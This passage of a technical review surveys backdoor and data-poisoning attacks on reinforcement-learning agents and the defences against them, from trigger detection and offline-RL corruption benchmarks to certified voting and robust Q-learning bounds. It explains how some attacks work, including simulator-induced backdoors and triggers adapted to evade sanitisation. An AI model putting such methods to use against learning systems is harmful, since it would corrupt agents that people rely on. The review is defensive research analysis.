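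Their comparison with TrojDRL is less reliable. For four games, they report the same trigger-free performance for TrojDRL as Cui and colleagues do, to two decimal places. But their figures for the damage TrojDRL does are exactly 50, 70 and 40 percentage points higher in Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders. At least one of the two tables probably contains mistakes.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) considers an attacker who supplies only the simulator and can neither change nor observe the agent's rewards. It claims that its attack, Daze, matches or beats earlier backdoor attacks under these limits and carries over from simulation to real robots. An attack without false rewards is plausible in principle. A simulator determines what follows each action, so when the trigger is present it could make every action except the target one lead to a bad outcome. The user's own reward function would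 then train the agent to choose the target action.

### Defences that look for the trigger

Kiourti and colleagues tried detectors designed for image classifiers on their actor-critic agents. One looks for separate groups among the inputs that lead to the same output. It missed the backdoor even when the researchers raised the poisoned share to 10%. Another, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that forces a particular output. It produced a recognisable trigger for the targeted Breakout agent but failed on the untargeted one, whose trigger leads to many different actions.

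*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes cleaning each observation before the agent acts on it. The defender collects observations known to be free of triggers, uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they vary, and removes any part of a new observation that lies outside those directions. A threshold sets how much to remove, and under the paper's assumptions some threshold always disables the backdoor while preserving the agent's score.

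Rathbun, Oprea and Amato tested this defence on PPO agents that played Q*bert with a Q-Incept backdoor. It cut the attack's success rate to 18% while the agents' score stayed high. But the cleaning left traces of the trigger, so the researchers ran the same cleaning procedure in advance and trained the agent to respond to those traces. After that, no threshold gave both a good score and a low attack success rate. Cui and colleagues report that their adjusted triggers also evaded the defence. The defence also needs clean observations, which a defender may not have if the attacker controls the environment.

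Two other defences, BIRD (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) and SHINE (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), retrain the agent to remove the backdoor. Vyas and colleagues tested both against TrojDRL, an attack designed for actor-critic agents, and against InfrectroRL in PPO agents. These are the average scores after each defence:

| Defence | Backdoor | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
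| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330 | 545 |
| SHINE | InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5 | 190 |
| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275 | 548 |
| BIRD | InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |

SHINE and BIRD both restored strong play against TrojDRL, with a near-perfect score in Pong. They failed against InfrectroRL, although Space Invaders scores after BIRD ranged from 115 to 620, the highest of which is close to an ordinary PPO agent's average of about 600. InfrectroRL edits an agent's weights after training, so its success is weak evidence of how either defence would perform against a newer attack on training, such as Q-Incept.

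## Learning from recorded data in which some states are false

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experiences and does not act in the environment while it trains. Developers use it where trial and error would be costly or dangerous, as in healthcare or driving. The records have the same form as those in a replay buffer, (s, a, r, s′), but they usually come from another policy.

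Errors are harder to correct in offline learning. When an agent with access to the environment overrates an action, it can try the action, receive less reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. An offline agent cannot try the action. Ordinary Q-learning is especially vulnerable because it tends to overestimate values, and nothing corrects a high estimate for an action that is rare in the data. Offline methods therefore keep the learned policy close to the recorded actions or lower the estimated values of actions that the data do not cover.

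Recorded data are also easier to falsify than live observations, because the attacker does not have to act in real time. But editing a finished recording cannot change what the recorded policy did, so any good experience the attacker has not altered stays in the dataset.

### A standard test of corrupted data

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compared offline methods on recordings of three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. The recordings come from another agent's training, so they contain both poor and good performance. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) used the same recordings and much the same test.

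Both studies alter 30% of the records. In the random version, every number in the state moves by a random amount, up to one standard deviation either way. In the adversarial version, the researchers first train an agent on clean data, then use its Q-function Qₚ to search the same range for the state in which the recorded action looks worst:

ŝ = argmin Qₚ(ŝ, a)

When a recorded state is false, the reward and next state still come from the true one. A step that kept a leaning robot upright might be recorded with a false posture in which the same step would make it fall, so the data would make a bad action look successful.

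The score is 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert. Yang and colleagues test the trained agents in a clean environment, so the scores reflect only what the agents learned.

These studies alter a state in one record but leave its copy in the neighbouring record unchanged, whereas a man in the middle would alter both. Altering only one copy may exaggerate the damage, as Sun and colleagues' results in Breakout suggest.

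### False current states and false next states

The robots' actions are continuous, so none of the learners is a DQN. Most of them learn Q-values but train a separate policy to choose the actions. These are average scores over the three robots under random corruption, calculated from Yang and colleagues' results with four training runs each:

| Learner | False current state | False next state | False action | False reward |
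|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 23.8 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 0.7 | 77.1 | 15.2 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 9.9 | 50.8 | 57.6 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 18.6 | 63.3 | 59.1 |
| RIQL | 39.4 | 57.6 | 72.7 | 70.5 |

Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards and next states. Its performance barely drops when the data is corrupted, but it never learns which actions were better. EDAC trains many Q-networks and lowers its value estimates for actions on which they disagree. It was the best learner when the actions were false but practically useless when the states were. CQL lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data. For all four methods that learn values, false states of either kind did more harm than false actions or rewards.

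IQL, or implicit Q-learning, was the most robust of the existing methods on average. It avoids the maximum over untried actions by learning a separate state value V(s), which leans towards the better recorded actions, and using r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. Its policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

The study sets β to 3, so an action worth 0.5 more than V(s) gets a weight of about 4.5, and one worth 0.5 less gets about 0.22. The better action therefore counts about 20 times as much. An action that never appears in the data gets no weight, no matter how high its estimated value is.

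Yang and colleagues tested whether this imitation step explains IQL's robustness. They kept its way of learning values but trained the policy only to maximise the learned Q. With 10% of each element corrupted, the score dropped almost to zero, well below behaviour cloning. A DQN may also be vulnerable because it too acts by maximising Q, but it only compares a short list of actions, and the experiment did not test a DQN.

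IQL still fails when next states are false. A false next state can produce a training target far from the others, and a squared loss gives such outliers great influence. RIQL, the researchers' improved version, uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones:

l(x) = x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

Suppose that nine records of an action have a target of 1 and a tenth, with a false next state, has a target of −20. With a squared loss, the estimate settles at their average, −1.1. The Huber loss with δ = 1 limits the gradient from each record to a magnitude of at most 1, so the estimate settles at about 0.89 instead.

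RIQL also rescales the observations and takes a low quantile of several Q-estimates instead of the lower of two. When Yang and colleagues removed each change in turn under mixed corruption, removing the Huber loss lowered performance most. The score tripled against false next states but rose only from 33.5 to 39.4 against false current states. This fits how the Huber loss works, because a false current state attaches a correct target to the wrong input, which leaves no outlier for the loss to restrain.

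These gains may be hard to reproduce in practice. The researchers searched for the best δ, quantile and number of Q-networks, and the settings they chose differ by robot and type of corruption. A defender with one corrupted dataset and no clean environment for testing would not know which settings to pick.

The adversarial test is also weaker than its name suggests. When only current states were false, all seven learners in the study scored higher, on average over the robots, under adversarial corruption than under random noise. RIQL, for example, scored 52.2 under adversarial corruption and 39.4 under random noise. Perhaps the adversarial search often ends in postures that the robot never adopts, where learning something false does little harm. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing attacks as inefficient because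 they rely on rigid local limits. This test has such a limit, because each altered state can be changed by the same amount, however much it matters. A method that does well in the test may therefore still fail against a better attack.

### Training towards flatter minima

Xu and Chen tried to make IQL and RIQL more robust by changing how they train, not what they learn from. They suspected that corrupted data lead a network into a sharp minimum, where a slight change to its weights raises the loss steeply. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, looks for a flat minimum instead. It replaces each ordinary weight update with three steps:

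1. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest: θ′ = θ + ρ ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at θ′.
3. Return to θ and use that gradient to update it.

For example, the losses 50x² and 0.5x² are both zero at x = 0, but at a distance of 0.1 they are 0.5 and 0.005. Ordinary training does not favour either minimum. SAM favours the flat one, but it requires a second gradient calculation for each update.

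Xu and Chen applied SAM only to the network for V(s). On HalfCheetah, this raised RIQL's average score from 26.0 to 29.0, while applying SAM to the policy or the Q-network alone lowered it to about 23.

The main results cover false current states and a mixture of false current states, actions and rewards. These are averages over the three robots, with three training runs each:

| Corruption | IQL | IQL with SAM | RIQL | RIQL with SAM |
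|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states | 34.7 | 46.1 | 33.5 | 39.3 |
| Random, mixture | 34.2 | 42.7 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Adversarial, states | 31.1 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 50.4 |
| Adversarial, mixture | 13.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 29.7 |

SAM raised IQL's score in all 12 combinations of robot and corruption. It lowered RIQL's score in 4 of the 12, although Xu and Chen claim consistent gains for both. IQL's large gain under the adversarial mixture comes almost entirely from Hopper, where the score rose from 16.3 to 55.3 with a standard deviation of 27.9. On the other two robots, the average rose only from 12.5 to 14.7.

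Xu and Chen also varied the share of false states on HalfCheetah. As it rose from 20% to 50%, IQL's score fell from 28.2 to 15.2 without SAM and from 32.2 to 20.0 with it. The decline was steady, without the sharp threshold between recovery and collapse seen in the online Atari experiments.

The explanation is less well supported than the gains. Xu and Chen show that SAM produces a smoother reward surface on HalfCheetah, but they do not show that corruption made the surface sharp, which would require a comparison with clean data. They also used different values of ρ for different robots and, in some cases, for random and adversarial corruption. They never falsified next states, the corruption that damaged ordinary IQL most.

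### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Tests like these only measure known attacks. A proof could cover every attack within some limit, but the limit has to be wide enough to matter. Yang and colleagues prove that corruption adds at most this much to IQL's loss of value:

[2R / (1 − γ)²] √(Mζ/N)

R is the largest possible reward, ζ is the total corruption, N is the number of records, and M, which is at least 1, measures how well the data cover the policy. The values of two policies can never differ by more than 2R/(1 − γ), so with the study's discount of γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if Mζ/N is below 0.0001. It is therefore uninformative when 30% of the records are substantially wrong.

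*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first certificates for offline reinforcement learning that a defender can compute for a particular policy. A certificate is a number of changes to the data that provably cannot alter a stated result. The certificates hold no matter how the attacker chooses the changes, and a poisoned trajectory (the record of one episode) may contain any states, actions and rewards.

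The defender divides the trajectories into, say, 50 parts and trains one policy on each. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory's contents. For Atari games, the rule adds up the trajectory's pixel values and takes the remainder after division by 50. Adding or removing a trajectory therefore affects only one part and the policy trained on it. In each state the 50 policies vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

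Suppose that 31 policies vote for "left" and 19 for "right". Each corrupted policy can move one vote from left to right, which narrows the gap by two. After five, the vote is 26 to 24 and left still wins. After six, it is 25 to 25, and the result depends on the rule for ties. In general, if n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two actions, the certified number is

K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not. (With more than two actions, the defender takes the smallest K over all the rivals.) Here K is 5 or 6, so five poisoned trajectories cannot change the action under any tie rule if the attacker adds or removes them.

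An attacker who falsifies states in existing recordings alters trajectories, which is more powerful. An altered trajectory may move from one part to another and corrupt two policies, so Wu and colleagues count it as two changes. With the same vote, the certificate holds under any tie rule for at most two altered trajectories, because three could produce a tie.

Wu and colleagues certified DQN and two distributional variants, QR-DQN (the quantile agent that Sun and colleagues call QRDQN) and C51, on two Atari games and a driving simulation called Highway. These are the average values of K over all the states in 20 test runs, with 50 policies and a simple vote:

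| Learner | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 16.78 | 2.07 | 7.16 |
| QR-DQN | 16.79 | 2.12 | 6.52 |
| C51 | 16.82 | 2.43 | 7.95 |

In Freeway, where the right move is nearly always to go forward, the policies mostly agree. In Breakout they often disagree, and about two changes are enough to invalidate the average certificate. The Freeway dataset has 121,892 trajectories and the Breakout dataset has 209,049, so the average DQN certificates cover about 0.014% and 0.001% of them, respectively. Even when all 50 policies agree, the vote cannot certify more than 25 changes. Splitting the data into more parts would raise this limit but leave each policy with less data.

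Voting can also lower scores when there is no attack. In Freeway, the DQN vote scored 10.95, compared with 12.00 for one DQN trained on all the data. In Breakout, it scored 60, compared with 98 for the single DQN, though the single DQN's scores varied enormously. Voting did not lower the score in Highway.

Wu and colleagues tried to widen the margins by adding up votes over several recent states. Using votes from the last four states raised DQN's average certificate in Freeway slightly, to 17.16. In Breakout, where the paddle often has to change direction, it lowered the certificate and cut the score to 15. A certificate only guarantees that the action stays the same, so a policy with a high certificate can still perform badly.

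### From one action to the total reward

A certificate for one action does not limit how much reward the agent can lose to an attack. In Breakout, most moves hardly matter while the ball is far away, but one wrong move as it reaches the paddle can lose a life. The average K can be high even if K is zero in a few states where a wrong move can lose a life.

If the environment is deterministic and K is at least 5 in every state the agent visits, five changes cannot alter any of its actions, so the episode and its reward stay the same. But if K is below 5 in even one state, the agent may take a different action there and enter states it never reached in the clean test, so the defender has to check the votes in those states too.

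Wu and colleagues do this with a tree search. For a given number of changes, they work out which actions an attacker could make the agent take in each state, follow every resulting path and report the lowest total reward. The tree can grow very fast, since 20 states with two possible actions each can give about a million paths. The search also needs a fixed starting state and a deterministic environment.

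They therefore certified only short stretches of play: 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout and all 30 steps of Highway. Without poisoning, the DQN vote earned only 4 points in those steps of Freeway and 2 in Breakout, so there was little reward to certify in either game.

### Certificates from noisy training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the tree search by using differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much one person's data can affect a published result. They add random noise to each weight update, so changing a few records can only slightly change the probability of producing any given policy. They train 50 policies this way and choose actions by vote. They certify the top action if its probability would stay above every other action's even after the largest possible shift.

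The same limit applies directly to the average total reward J:

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) [J(clean) − bδ]

Here b is the largest possible total reward, δ is a small allowance for rare failures, and ε measures how far the probabilities can shift. Changing more records increases ε, and adding more noise reduces it. If δ is negligible, the agent is guaranteed at least 61% of the clean reward when ε is 0.5, and half when ε is about 0.69. The guarantee holds for random environments and continuous actions, and episodes can be any length.

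Liu and colleagues compared their average certificates for single actions with COPA's, choosing a noise level that gave roughly similar scores on clean data:

| Learner and game | COPA, trajectories | COPA, score | Noisy training, trajectories | Noisy training, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Freeway | 10.1 | 16.4 | 58.7 | 16.6 |
| DQN, Breakout | 6.6 | 325.7 | 7.6 | 320.8 |
| C51, Freeway | 9.7 | 16.4 | 37.8 | 15.3 |
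| C51, Breakout | 6.3 | 330.1 | 9.3 | 270.4 |

The improvement is large in Freeway and small for DQN in Breakout. C51 improved more in Breakout but lost almost a fifth of its score in doing so. Noise also lowers the starting score, since a DQN trained without noise scored 20.1 in Freeway and 385.4 in Breakout.

In their most striking comparison, Liu and colleagues guarantee at least half the total reward in Freeway with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, and give COPA's figure as 0.008%. Most of that gap appears to come from the size of the datasets. Liu and colleagues used 976 Freeway trajectories, of which 7.17% is about 70. COPA's percentage corresponds to about 10 of the 121,892 trajectories in its own paper. The improvement is therefore about sevenfold in the number of poisoned trajectories, compared with about nine-hundredfold in the percentage.

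In Freeway, the average DQN certificate covers changes to about 146 of two million individual records, or 0.007%, while the standard corruption test would alter 600,000. A man in the middle who falsified a fifth of all observations during recording would alter practically every trajectory, far more than either method's certificates cover. The certificates suit a narrower threat, such as a contributor who slips a few bad recordings into a large shared dataset. They also do not cover an agent that keeps learning from a live stream of data, for which proofs about Q-learning establish other kinds of limits.

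The guarantee also covers only the average reward over the noise in training, so a developer who trains and deploys one policy could get less than the certified reward, even if the attacker stays within the limit.

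## Q-learning methods with proven limits on the damage

Theorists have proven limits on how far the values learned by Q-learning on a live stream of data can end up from the true ones when a certain share of the observations is false. The proofs apply to agents that keep their values in a table, and they assume the attacker cannot choose which observations to falsify.

### What false next states do to a table

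A basic limit takes only a few lines to derive. The derivation is an illustration, not a published theorem, and it makes these assumptions:

- The agent keeps its values in a table, keeps visiting every state and action, and lets each estimate settle at the average of its training targets.
- The rewards and the current state are always true.
- After any state and action, the observed next state is false with probability e.
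- The attacker picks false states from those in the table, by a fixed rule.

The value of a state is the value of its best action. Let V be the gap between the highest and lowest true state values. A false next state changes a training target by at most γV. Since a share e of the updates use a false next state, the average target changes by at most γeV.

The targets also rely on other estimates in the table, which are wrong for the same reason. If E is the largest error in the table, those estimates add at most γE to the error in a target. Therefore

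E ≤ γeV + γE, which gives E ≤ γeV / (1 − γ)

With a discount of 0.9, a V of 10 and 5% of next states false, the average target moves by at most 0.45 and the learned values by at most 4.5, so a small share of false states could produce an error of almost half the range. Once more than about 11% of next states are false, the limit exceeds V and is no longer useful. With a discount of 0.99, this happens at about 1%.

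The actual harm may be far smaller than the limit. If the attacker always shows the same false state, or draws one at random from the whole table, every average target contains the same constant, which doesn't affect how the actions rank. In a task that never ends, the agent then learns the policy that would be best with a discount of γ(1 − e), or 0.855 instead of 0.9, so it gives slightly less weight to future rewards. To do more harm, the attacker has to make good actions appear to lead to bad states, and bad actions to good ones. Against such an attacker, the limit guarantees that the agent ranks two actions correctly only if their true values differ by more than 9.

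### False rewards can do unlimited damage

False rewards can take values that are not already in the table. Maity and Mitra (2024) prove in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* that false rewards in a small share of steps can push the values learned by ordinary Q-learning arbitrarily far from the true ones.

In a version of their example, going left earns 1 and going right loses 1. In 1% of steps, the attacker reports −299 for left and +299 for right. The average observed reward is then −2 for left and +2 for right, so the agent learns to go right. Larger false rewards would increase the error without limit. DQN's usual clipping of rewards to between −1 and 1 prevents this, because false rewards in 1% of steps can then move an average by at most 0.02.

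### Averages that resist outliers

The Huber loss in RIQL reduces the influence of an outlier, and a median does not depend on how extreme the outlier is. If nine training targets are 0.9 and a tenth is falsified to −10, their mean is −0.19 but their median is still 0.9.

If rewards contain no randomness, the median equals the true reward as long as most observations are unfalsified. If transitions contain no randomness, the agent could similarly take the next state it observed most often as the true one. But when real outcomes vary, the median can be a poor estimate of the mean. If an action leads to a state worth 0 60% of the time and to a state worth 10 otherwise, the mean is 4 and the median is 0.

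A trimmed mean limits extreme values and averages the rest. Maity and Mitra (2026) base a Q-learning algorithm, Robust Async-Q, on it in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, first released in September 2025. The algorithm handles only false rewards, and the agent always observes the true next state.

These methods use the Huber contamination model, in which each reward is independently corrupted with a fixed probability q, which must be below one half. The attacker may know everything that has happened so far and can replace a corrupted reward with any number, but cannot choose which rewards are corrupted. The probability q corresponds to the attack probability p in the Atari experiments, but applies to rewards.

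At each step, Robust Async-Q does the following:

1. It adds the observed reward to a list for the current state and action.
2. It uses half of that list to set a lower and an upper cut-off.
3. It moves any reward in the other half that lies outside the cut-offs to the nearer one, then takes the average.
4. If this average is implausibly large, or if training has only just begun, it uses 0 instead.
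5. It makes an ordinary Q-learning update with the result in place of the latest reward.

The main theorem limits the largest error in the table, with high probability. One part of the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, as in ordinary Q-learning without an attack. The other part remains however long the agent trains, and is of the order of

σ√q / (λ(1 − γ))

Here σ is an upper bound on both the average rewards and their standard deviations, and λ is the share of steps the agent spends on its least-visited combination of state and action. The limit on the damage does not depend on the size of the false rewards, so an attacker cannot raise it by reporting −1,000,000 instead of −1,000.

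The agent needs to know λ and an upper limit on q. If it assumes 2% when the true share is 1%, it gets only the guarantee for 2%. It also needs σ, but Maity and Mitra give a variant that replaces σ with a function that grows over time and eventually exceeds it. When the data come from one continuous run, successive states depend on each other, so the agent keeps only widely spaced steps. To space them, it needs to know roughly how long an earlier state keeps affecting later ones.

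These orders of magnitude leave out a constant, which is about 100 in the experiments. In one test, average rewards lay between 0 and 10, the noise had a variance of 5, and up to 1% of rewards were false. At 1%, the theory guarantees only that the estimate of an average reward is within about 22 of the truth, while always guessing 5 would be off by at most 5. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but its guaranteed accuracy is better than that of the constant guess only when less than about 0.05% of rewards are false.

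### An error that more data cannot remove

Maity and Mitra also prove that, for any learning method, some environment and attack produce an error of at least the order of σ√q/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1/4, regardless of how much data the agent collects.

The proof uses two environments that look identical to the agent. In a simple version, the reward in the first environment is always 0, but the attacker reports 10 in 1% of steps. In the second, the reward really is 10 in 1% of steps, and the attacker's false rewards follow the same pattern as the honest ones. The true average reward is 0 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so at a discount of 0.9 the true values differ by 1. Because the agent sees the same data in both, its estimate must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

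The published bound covers only false rewards, but similar reasoning applies to next states. If an action always leads to state A but the attacker reports state B 5% of the time, the agent cannot distinguish it from an action that really leads to B 5% of the time, however much data it collects. If the two states differ in value by 10 and the discount is 0.9, the action's true value differs by 0.45 between the two cases.

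The lower bound does not contain λ, but the limit for Robust Async-Q does. With 25 states and 10 actions, λ cannot exceed 1/250, so including λ makes the limit at least 250 times larger.

### Updating the table in batches

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, released in July 2026, remove λ from the remaining error and allow false next states as well as false rewards. Separate coins decide whether each is false, and the two coins may be correlated. Their algorithm, BR-Async-Q, divides training into batches and works as follows:

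1. It freezes the Q-table at the start of a batch.
2. At each step, it records the observed reward and looks up the value of the observed next state in the frozen table.
3. At the end of the batch, it calculates a trimmed mean of the rewards for each state and action, and limits its size.
4. It averages the next-state values for each state and action, after limiting them to a fixed range.
5. It adds the discounted average from step 4 to the reward from step 3, and moves the table entry part of the way towards the sum.

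The frozen table serves much the same purpose as a DQN's target network, but BR-Async-Q updates its table very rarely. For a million steps and a discount of 0.9, the theorem requires about 280 updates, each of which moves every entry halfway to its new target. Averaging over a batch makes each update less noisy, which removes λ from the remaining error.

With e as the share of false next states and q as the share of false rewards, the error that remains is of the order of the larger of these two terms:

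σe / (1 − γ)² and σ√q / (1 − γ)

When only rewards are false, this matches the lower bound. At a discount of 0.9, the two terms are equal if 1% of next states and 1% of rewards are false. Above 1%, the term for next states is larger.

The trimmed mean protects only the rewards. The algorithm's limits already keep every value in the table within the range used in step 4, so step 4 leaves next-state values unchanged and takes their ordinary average. The damage from false next states is limited because, as in the simple derivation, the attacker can only bring in values from the table. The two results have the same form, because V can be of the order of σ/(1 − γ). If the rewards are true, ordinary Q-learning with a suitable learning rate should therefore have an error of the same order. BR-Async-Q's contribution is to keep the table bounded when rewards are false too.

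The theorem also assumes that the agent always observes its true current state. In a continuous run, each next state becomes the current state one step later, so the agent could learn the true next state by waiting. Maity and Mitra avoid this by assuming that each current state is drawn independently, and they say the analysis extends naturally to continuous runs. But in a continuous run, protection against false next states would either be unnecessary, because the agent could wait, or have to allow for false current states too. The theorem does not cover false current states, which arise when a man in the middle falsifies both.

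### What the simulations test

In the main simulations of BR-Async-Q, the environment had 100 states, 40 actions and a discount factor of 0.5. The attacker replaced between 0.1% and 1% of rewards and next states with rewards of around −1,000,000 and randomly drawn states. On average over 100 runs, ordinary Q-learning had very large errors, while BR-Async-Q settled near the true values.

Almost all the damage to ordinary Q-learning came from the false rewards. True average rewards were between 0 and 10, so true state values were between 0 and 20. By the simple limit, falsifying 1% of next states could move the learned values by at most 0.2, while the false rewards could move them by about 20,000. The false states were also random, which only makes an agent slightly short-sighted, so these results are very weak evidence about a deliberate attack on states.

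The simulation settings also fall outside the theorem's conditions. With 4,000 combinations of state and action, the theorem requires batches of more than a million steps, but Maity and Mitra tested batch lengths of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000. Even the longest allows an average of only 2.5 visits to each combination. The published formula for the cut-offs requires more than 1,500 rewards per combination, even with no false rewards and only 95% confidence in a single estimate. In a batch of 1,000 steps, at least 3,000 combinations get no visits, and the algorithm sets their estimates to zero. BR-Async-Q may work well under these conditions, but the simulations do not test its guarantee.

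Maity and Mitra tested the earlier algorithm and its variant on three small games, FrozenLake, CliffWalking and Taxi, with 10% to 30% of certain rewards false. These tests have a similar problem. When more than about 4% are false, the published formula puts the lower cut-off above the upper one, so Maity and Mitra must have set the cut-offs some other way.

CliffWalking shows why a score recorded during training can mislead. The agent normally loses 100 points when it steps off a cliff, but the attacker sometimes reports a gain of up to 100,000 instead, so an agent that keeps falling can appear to be doing extremely well. The researchers therefore paused learning and tested the agents with true rewards, and the robust agents did better than ordinary ones.

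### When the attacker chooses what to falsify

In the Huber model, a coin flip decides whether the attacker can falsify each next state, so the attacker cannot concentrate the false states on one action. The simple derivation needs this because e is the probability of a false next state after any particular action. Without the coin flip, an attacker who falsifies only 1% of all next states could falsify every one that follows an action making up 1% of the data.

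*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who inspects a finished dataset and replaces any share ε of the records. For a table with d combinations of state and action and episodes of H steps, no method can guarantee that the loss of total reward stays below the order of dHε. Any guarantee is worthless once ε reaches about 1/d, which is 0.025% of the data when there are 4,000 combinations. The rarest combination makes up at most that share, so an attacker who can alter that much controls all the agent's data on that combination.

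Zhang and colleagues also prove that when the data don't cover all states and actions, an offline method generally cannot be robust without knowing how much of the data is false. Defenders seldom know this amount, and the agent will be exposed if they underestimate it and overly cautious if they overestimate it.

### From tables to deep networks

Both robust algorithms keep a separate list of observations for each state-action pair. The 32-node computer network has far too many states for that, and in a neural network a false target for one state also changes the estimates for other states. The simple derivation works only if each update multiplies earlier errors by at most γ. That is true for a table, but fitting a neural network to the targets can increase the errors.

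Some proofs cover agents that do not store values in a table. In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, Maity and Mitra (2025) consider false rewards when values are a weighted sum of features, but their agent only estimates the value of a fixed policy and does not learn which actions to take.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers nonlinear functions, including neural networks in principle. The attacker falsifies rewards and next states during data collection, so one false step can change the rest of an episode. The method gives less weight to records that are unlike the others, because a false record does the most harm where there are few accurate ones to outweigh it. Under the paper's assumptions, the attack adds a loss proportional to the total corruption divided by the number of episodes.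 If the attacker falsifies a constant share of the data, that loss does not disappear as the dataset grows.

The assumptions are hard to check for a DQN. The network must be able to represent exactly both the true Q-values and the targets produced from any set of next-state values. The data must cover the best policy well, and the learner must know the total amount of corruption. Calculating the weights exactly would also require comparing every pair of functions the network can represent. Ye and colleagues developed a practical version that scored about twice as high on corrupted data as the best earlier method of its type, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

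A replay buffer adds a further problem because a DQN reuses false experiences, whereas BR-Async-Q averages fresh observations in each batch. Prioritised replay may also draw each false experience more often than each honest one. If 5% of the buffer is false, and the differences are 0.53 for false experiences and 0.1 for honest ones, as in the worked example near the start, an agent that samples in proportion to these differences would draw false experiences about 22% of the time. Unless training corrects for the uneven sampling, the simple limit rises from 4.5 to about 20, twice the range of the state values.

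The robust table methods also learn from a fixed behaviour policy, which chooses actions based on true states and keeps trying every action. False observations therefore corrupt what the agent learns but don't change which data it collects. A DQN under attack may stop visiting the states it needs to correct its mistakes. The proofs don't cover this case because they require λ to stay above zero.

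Most of the attack rates in the deep-learning experiments are too high for the theory to give a useful limit. With the usual Atari discount of 0.99, the simple limit at p = 0.2 is almost 20 times the range of the state values, so it cannot explain why agents in Breakout and Pong recovered when attacked at that rate. The attacker in those experiments could only change pixels slightly, while the derivation lets an attacker substitute any state in the table. A tighter limit for deep agents would have to account for how much a small change to an observation can alter the network's estimates.
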